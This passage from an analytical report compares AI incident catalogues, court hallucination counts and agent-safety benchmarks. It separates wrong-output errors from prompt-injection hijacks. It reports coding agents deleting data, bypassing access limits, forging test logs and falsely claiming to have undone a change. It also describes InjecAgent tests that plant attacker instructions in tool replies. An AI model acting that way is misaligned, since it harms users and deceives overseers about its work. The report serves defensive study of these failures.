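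Each catalogue is also more likely to include one class of error than the other. The registry excludes much harm from text alone, so its 36 records of people acting on output don't reliably show how common corrupted-output errors are. ROGUE-AI includes only incidents that involve an action through a tool, and only 6 of its 199 incidents have invented facts as their root cause. Comparing those 6 with the 82 cases of untrusted instructions would mainly show the effect of this requirement.

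A count of records does not measure how much harm the incidents caused. A support bot that misleads 10,000 customers about refunds and an agent that sends one email to the wrong person may each get one record.

A firm can better estimate how many errors its own agent makes because it knows how often the agent ran. Suppose the invoice assistant lists 4,000 totals in a quarter and suppliers report three errors. The firm compares a random sample of 400 totals with its purchase orders and finds six wrong, or 1.5 percent. That suggests about 60 errors in the quarter, with a 95 percent range of roughly 30 to 130, so suppliers reported only a small fraction of them.

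Sampling works less well for hijacks because a sample of 400 messages would probably miss a rare one. The firm should instead compare every outgoing message with what users requested. If it finds one hijack after the assistant has read 10,000 outside emails, it can report that rate alongside the 1.5 wrong totals per 100 invoices. The two rates have different units, so the firm has to multiply each by its volume and average loss to compare the costs.

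### Counts of wrong content

Records from outside the two catalogues suggest that the catalogues miss many failures involving false claims. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures. The table shows some of the most common types of failure and those that involve false claims.

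| Type of failure | Issues |
|---|---|
| Breaking a user's instruction or constraint | 221 |
| Deleting data, code or system files | 134 |
| Bypassing an access limit | 100 |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 |
| Presenting unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 |

An issue can have several labels, so the last three rows cover between 86 and 189 issues, or 16 to 35 percent of the total. These issues are not all corrupted-output errors, because some developers probably noticed the false claim before relying on it. In one case, a developer told an agent only to add new code, but the agent changed a configuration file and then falsely claimed to have undone the change. The change was a mistaken action, and the false claim could have caused further harm if the developer had believed it.

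The study cannot show whether such failures outnumber hijacks, because Al Hasan and Biswas looked only for harm during ordinary, well-intentioned use. They rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity. The share among all failures is probably lower, since people have more reason to report a deleted project than a minor annoyance.

Court decisions give a much larger count of wrong content. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a party relied on material an AI invented, usually a legal citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025. According to Vaquill, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026. That is more than ten times the number of eligible incidents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue.

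Courts are unusually good places to find this error because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each citation and judges publish their decisions. An invented source in a company's internal memo may mislead its readers without anyone recording it. The total shows that reliance on false content is common in at least one field, but it can't be used to estimate a rate for agents, partly because many of the court cases involve chatbots instead.

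General incident databases sort their entries by themes that do not match the classes used here. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The group for errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records has 19 incidents, and the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse has 11. Atherton warns that the group sizes do not measure how often such incidents happen. For example, the batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older local reports there.

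Those groups also don't reliably separate corrupted-output errors from control-hijacking errors. The agent group includes advice from an internal Meta agent that reportedly led to sensitive data being exposed to unauthorized employees. If an employee followed that advice, the incident was a corrupted-output error. Another group, on chatbots and personal harm, includes an allegation that ChatGPT discouraged a man from seeking medical care before a pulmonary embolism. An analyst would have to reclassify each incident before counting either kind of error.

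In early December 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 19,660 AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). The monitor finds them by grouping news articles about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A misread invoice that never makes the news is therefore not counted. The total also covers every kind of AI, and it can't be used to compare how often agents produce wrong content with how often they are hijacked.

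### What benchmarks leave out

Testing also emphasises attacks. InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 tests. Kumar and colleagues compared these tests with their registry and found that every one puts an attacker's instruction in a tool's reply. None covers the kind of failure in the registry's 92 records that involve no adversary.

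A vendor could therefore score perfectly on InjecAgent and still sell an assistant that pays Alder Paint instead of Alder Print. Similarly, in ROGUE-AI's replications, untrusted instructions never led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do harm, but ordinary hazards did.

Like InjecAgent, most of the 40 agent safety benchmarks in a review cited by Wang and colleagues test risks from outside the agent. Some newer benchmarks cover accidents. SABER, for instance, gives coding agents ordinary tasks and checks the final state of the project for damage.

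Incident counts can show such a gap, but they do not measure how often each failure happens, so they cannot determine how many tests each class deserves. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and how it recovers from errors, without adding any attacker's text. Wang and colleagues would also pair each test with a matched control and judge harm from the system's final state. For the invoice assistant, such tests could include two suppliers with similar names, a payment that fails halfway through, and an invoice in an unexpected currency. A separate set could check the assistant's totals against known correct answers, since a test for harmful tool calls alone would miss a misread figure.
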